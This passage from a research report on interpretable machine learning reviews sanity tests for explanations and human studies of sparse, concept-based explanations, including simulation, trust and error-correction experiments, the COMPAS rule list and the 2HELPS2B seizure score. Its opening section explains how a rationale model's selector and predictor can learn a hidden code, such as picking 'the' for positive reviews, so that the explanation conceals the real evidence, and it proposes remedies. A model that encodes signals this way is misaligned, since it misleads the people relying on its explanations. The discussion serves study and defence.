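Rationale models have a similar problem. The predictor sees only the words the selector picks, but the selector reads the whole text, and training rewards both networks for getting the label right. They can therefore develop a code in which the selected words signal the label. In film reviews, the selector could pick "the" whenever the review is positive and "a" whenever it is negative, and the predictor would learn that "the" means positive. The one-word explanation would correctly identify the word the predictor used, but the reader would learn nothing about why the review counts as positive.

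A sparsity penalty makes this more attractive. Real evidence may take ten words, while a code takes one, or none if an empty selection stands for "negative". Ji and colleagues warn that giving a network a separate component for its explanation doesn't make the explanation meaningful without further constraints. One constraint in their survey rewards selections that are informative about the label and charges for all other information about the input:

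$$\text{maximise}\quad I(\text{selection};\text{label}) - \beta\, I(\text{selection};\text{input}),$$

where $I$ measures shared information and $\beta$ sets the charge. This alone doesn't prevent a code. In a balanced task with two classes, the label is one bit of information, so a one-bit code gets the full reward at the lowest possible charge.

Other remedies make the code harder to learn or less useful:

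- Train the predictor on randomly selected words, so that it never learns the selector's code. The selector then has to find words that are informative to a predictor that has not adapted to it.
- Add another network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, and penalise the selector when it succeeds. A code leaves all the real evidence behind, so the penalty would be high. The drawback is longer explanations, because the selector has to pick every piece of evidence, including repetitions.
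- Choose the words by a method that gets no feedback from the predictor, then train the predictor on them. This removes the incentive to develop a code, although the choice of words may still happen to correlate with the label.

A test equivalent to the random-word control would let the selector choose only among words such as "the", "a" and "of". If accuracy stayed high, the selector's choice of words would have to encode the label. In Lei and colleagues' experiments on beer reviews, nearly all the words selected for predicting the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance, so a crude code of this kind is unlikely there. InterpretCC's gating layer could also encode the label in what it selects.

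### What passing a test leaves open

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the random-weights and shuffled-labels tests as necessary but not sufficient. The other tests are also better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones.

| Test | What a bad result establishes | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights or shuffled labels | the map barely depends on what the network learned | whether the map is informative or just noisy |
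| Deceptive classifier | the method can miss the feature behind every real decision | whether another attack would work |
| Agreement between methods | the methods rank features differently, perhaps for good reasons | whether they share a blind spot |
| Random concept layer | high accuracy does not require meaningful concepts | whether class information enters through the concept labels |
| Random words | the model does not need the names to be accurate | whether each name fits its score |
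| Concept precision | the explanation lists concepts that annotators did not find | whether the model detected them or inferred them from context |
| Predictor trained on random selections | the selected words are not enough without a code | whether the original predictor used them in the way a reader would expect |

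## Studies with people and reports from use

An explanation can pass every test in the previous section and still not help the person who reads it. People might use an explanation to simulate the model (predict what it will output), decide how far to trust the model, or notice and correct its mistakes. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can make no difference to another, or even make it harder.

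### Seven items, plus or minus two

Developers often justify a limit on explanation length with a number from psychology. Rudin writes that sparsity is a useful measure of interpretability for structured data because people can handle at most 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once. The five-feature limit in *Take 5* is based on the same number, which comes from a 1956 article by George Miller.

Miller reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone and had to identify it from a known set. They began to make mistakes when the set had more than about six tones. In the other, people heard a list of digits, letters or words and repeated it from memory, typically managing about seven items. Miller argued that the two limits work differently and suspected that the similar numbers were a coincidence.

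An "item" can also be a chunk, a familiar unit made of several smaller parts. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, nine letters that are easier to remember as the three chunks CIA, FBI and NSA. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, whom Rudin also cites, put the memory limit closer to four chunks for tasks in which people can't regroup or rehearse the items.

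These memory limits all concern what people can remember with nothing in front of them. Someone reading a list of ten weights can look back at it, so they don't have to hold all ten in memory as they would to repeat a ten-digit number. Memory matters more when the reader has to combine items mentally, for example by adding up contributions or working through nested conditions. But it doesn't follow from Miller's or Cowan's work that an explanation with seven concepts is readable and one with twelve isn't. Researchers need experiments with explanations to find out how many concepts are too many.

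### Predicting what a sparse layer will do

Wong and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to simulate an ImageNet classifier with either a dense or a sparse decision layer. In each task, the workers saw five features that the layer uses for one class. Each feature was shown as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph that the model rated most likely to belong to the class. The tasks didn't name the class, so workers couldn't succeed just by looking for, say, an ostrich.

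Wong and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks for each layer, with five workers per task, and took a majority vote weighted by the workers' confidence. The vote was right in 63.02% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense one, compared with 33.33% for guessing. In some tasks, the right photograph showed an object from another class. The vote was still right more often with the sparse layer in those tasks (57.33% against 30.64%), so the workers were predicting the model's output and not just the correct label.

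However, both groups saw five features, so the experiment didn't test whether short lists are easier to read than long ones. Five features revealed more about a layer that uses 39 per class on average than about one that uses 2,048, which fits the earlier finding that a dense layer's largest weights often don't account for its accuracy.

The task was also quite easy. The right photograph came from the top 0.01% of test images by probability for the class, and the next best came from between the 98th and 99th percentiles. The vote was still wrong in more than a third of tasks with the sparse layer. Wong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network because the synthetic images for ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, so people might do worse with an ordinary network.

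### Which kinds of length slow readers down

Lage and colleagues varied the explanations themselves. They wrote sets of rules by hand, in the style of a machine-learned model, about which foods or medicines suit various aliens. They chose aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to make a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would alter its correctness. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments, but analysed only the 367 who passed the practice questions and answered every question within five minutes.

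The table shows how each change to the rules affected the time people took to reach a correct answer, in seconds.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named and defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

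A new concept is a combination of facts that the reader has to evaluate before applying a rule, such as "rainy, and either calm or grumpy". Increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added about 24 seconds, while increasing the number of lines from two to ten added only eight or nine. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence on lines and output terms is a little unclear, because Lage and colleagues write that these effects were significant only for foods, but the p-values in their table suggest that they were significant only for medicines.

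Surprisingly, people were faster when a concept was written out wherever it was needed than when it was named and defined separately. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. A doctor with only 30 seconds for each case might make more mistakes instead.

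The results suggest that a penalty that weights every term equally is a poor measure of a reader's effort. The XOR rule from the earlier section has four terms but only two concepts, each used twice, and the repetition probably adds little effort. A rule with four different concepts would be just as long but might take much longer to apply. However, the concepts in this study were logical puzzles, and a familiar concept such as "striped wing" may be easier to handle.

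### How many concepts people can check

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 familiar visual concepts. The workers ticked the concepts they could see. The interface used the ticks to calculate scores for four classes of scene, and the workers guessed which class the model had predicted. Another group saw example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

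| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts present in the photograph that the worker ticked. For the concept lists, the last column shows how often the worker's ticks gave the model's prediction the highest score. Guessing would give 25%. Ticking the concepts perfectly would give 100%, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation matched the model's prediction when the correct concepts were filled in. The mistakes therefore came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

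Lengthening the list from 8 to 32 concepts hardly affected simulation, but people took almost three times as long. They spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds instead of 2.2, which may be why they recognised fewer. People did nearly as well with the example photographs as with the concepts, and took less time. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so differences of a few points in the last column mean little.

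Concepts can also be hard for networks to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a network's features to detect the bird attributes in CUB. On a precision measure adjusted for how common each label is, the median score was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. If a cardinal is easier to detect from a network's features than the colour of its bill, the network seems unlikely to recognise the cardinal by first identifying the colour.

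Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked what length people would accept. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing a chart of the share of the model's predictions that each reproduces. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, so 60% preferred at least 16, well above Miller's range. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, although this limit reflects what people preferred, not the point at which they stopped understanding. The preferences also depend on the shares in the chart, since people might accept a longer list if it reproduced many more predictions. The participants had little experience of machine learning, so a developer looking for faults might choose differently.

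### Noticing when the model is wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a short, transparent model helps people predict its output, follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

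In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even the people who saw no coefficients.

Being able to simulate the model didn't make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model's estimates were more accurate than the participants', so following it would have helped them. But those who saw the transparent two-feature model followed it no more closely than those who saw the hidden eight-feature model.

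The study used the last two apartments to test whether people notice errors. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

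The other two experiments suggest a reason. When people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those who could see its coefficients corrected its errors better than in the first two experiments. When people saw a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of visible coefficients essentially disappeared. Even two coefficients may be enough to distract people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the model's details overloaded participants, who then overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

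This seems to conflict with Rudin's account of the New York electrical grid, where reading the models helped researchers find errors in the data. But those researchers had time to study the models and could change them, while these participants were laypeople judging one apartment after another. The result also seems to conflict with the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, in which radiologists overruled a mistaken system more often when it highlighted parts of the X-ray. Unlike coefficients, which direct attention to the model, the highlights may have directed the radiologists' attention to the case.

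### Trust and the Clarity score

Panousis and Marcos ran a trust study to test whether their Clarity score, which combines accuracy, sparsity and concept precision, matches people's judgement. Fifty participants each looked at 30 explanations of bird classifications. Each explanation listed the active concepts for one photograph, in green if they supported the prediction and in red if they opposed it. Participants rated how likely the model was to be right, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

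| Measure of the model | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Concept precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

Panousis and Marcos then used Clarity and sparsity together to predict trust. The standardised coefficients were 0.974 for Clarity and 0.001 for sparsity, so sparsity no longer predicted trust once they controlled for Clarity. They conclude that the combination of sparsity, precision and accuracy drives trust, not how crowded the list looks.

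The study has too little data to support such a precise conclusion. The 1,500 ratings cover 800 explanations of 100 photographs, which implies eight models, and the p-values in the table match a sample of eight. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation between sparsity and trust runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval for concept precision includes 0.97, so the study can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone. Sparsity is also one of the three parts of Clarity, so controlling for Clarity removes some of the effect the analysis is meant to measure.

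The models also fall into two groups. Those trained on human concept labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those that relied on CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust. The safest reading is that people trust a model more when the concepts it lists are correct.

A good explanation should raise trust when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong, so higher trust isn't always better. This study's average trust score for each model isn't enough to tell whether that happened. The more accurate models tended to get lower trust scores, although with eight models this could be chance.

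### Short models for arrests and seizures

Two of the best-known short models in this field are not neural networks. The first is a rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
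4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found these rules by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.01$, each extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most possible rule lists without testing them, and it found the best list for this dataset in under a minute. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules have similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

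The rule list needs only three inputs (age, sex and prior offences), so by the earlier calculation about 3% of its forms would contain a typing error, compared with 73% of forms with 130 entries. These percentages don't measure wrong predictions, and an error on the short form is more likely to cause one. If a clerk enters the age of a man with no prior offences as 20 instead of 24, the rule list switches from "no arrest" to "arrest", whereas one wrong answer out of 130 may barely change a score. The stronger argument for the short form is that the man can check all three entries himself.

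The comparison is good evidence that predicting arrests doesn't take 130 factors. It is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it might well be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is also not a report from use, since Rudin writes that the result has not slowed the courts' move towards proprietary models.

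The second short model, the 2HELPS2B score, has come closer to medical practice. It estimates hospital patients' risk of seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes the score's six items, which are the patient's history of seizures and five patterns in the recording. Several studies have validated the score in emergency departments and intensive care.

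Its developers fitted it with RiskSLIM, a method Rudin describes. RiskSLIM looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that keep the prediction error low, and adds a fixed penalty for every item that gets any points. This penalty is the L0 penalty introduced at the start of this report, and the restriction to small whole numbers lets a doctor add up the points mentally. Finding the best points is computationally hard, but RiskSLIM can do it within minutes for a moderate number of variables.

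The score is useful because many seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so doctors need an EEG to detect them. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out that monitoring some patients for a long time can leave others without access. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* notes that risk estimates from the first recording may help doctors decide how long to monitor each patient.

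However, better monitoring decisions don't necessarily save lives. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial with 364 patients. Continuous monitoring detected more seizure activity than two 20-minute recordings, but mortality after six months was similar. The score could still save money and equipment.

2HELPS2B relies on a specialist to recognise the patterns in the EEG. If a neural network did this instead, the six-item sum would be just as readable, but a doctor couldn't tell from it whether the network had recognised the patterns correctly. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem.

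### Finding faults in neural classifiers

Reports on neural classifiers come mainly from researchers testing their own methods, not from hospitals or companies that use them. The most convincing case is a fault that Wong and colleagues found in Debiased-BERT, a language model that labels comments as toxic or not. Other researchers had trained it to correct an earlier model, Toxic-BERT, which had learned to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity.

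Wong and colleagues gave Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT sparse decision layers and used LIME to find the words that activate each remaining feature. In Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the words for the features that indicate toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer stood out among the words for those features, but they made up 43% of the words for the features that indicate a comment is *not* toxic. Debiased-BERT's training had apparently reversed the bias instead of removing it.

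To check this, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had labelled correctly. The sparse model then labelled 74.4% of them "not toxic", and the original dense model gave the same label to 62.2% of the altered comments. The sparse layer thus led researchers to a fault that was hard to see in the decision layer of the original model, which people could already download. The final evidence came from running the model on altered comments, which needs no sparse layer, but the short list of features suggested which word to try.

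Wong and colleagues also traced individual errors on ImageNet. If $W_{p,i}$ and $W_{t,i}$ are the weights of feature $i$ for the predicted class and the true class, and $f_i$ is the feature's value, then

$$\gamma_i = (W_{p,i} - W_{t,i})\, f_i$$

measures how much the feature favours the wrong class over the right one. Suppose the wrong class is ahead by 1.0, and one feature has a value of 2 and weights of 0.8 and 0.1. Its $\gamma$ is 1.4, so setting the feature to zero puts the true class ahead by 0.4. In the network they used for the study with people, changing the single worst feature in this way corrected 26% of all errors.

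A further study tested whether people could see what had misled the model. Mechanical Turk workers looked at misclassified photographs without knowing the correct class or the predicted one. They judged that the problematic feature matched the photograph in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In many cases, then, the model had responded to something that was in the picture but was associated with the wrong class.

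*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* describes a case in which its model, M-CBM, misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction. This kind of correction is more practical with named concepts than with unnamed features, because a dermatologist who sees no such nests in the image could reject the concept without knowing anything about the network.

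But the skin lesion is a single example, and the researchers already knew the correct diagnosis. The ImageNet corrections also relied on knowing the answer, since calculating $\gamma$ requires the true class. In a clinic, a dermatologist would have to decide which concepts to reject without knowing the diagnosis, and might turn a right prediction into a wrong one by removing a correct concept. The apartment experiments give some reason for caution, because people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. A useful trial would give dermatologists both correct and incorrect predictions, let them switch concepts off, and count how many diagnoses improve and how many get worse.
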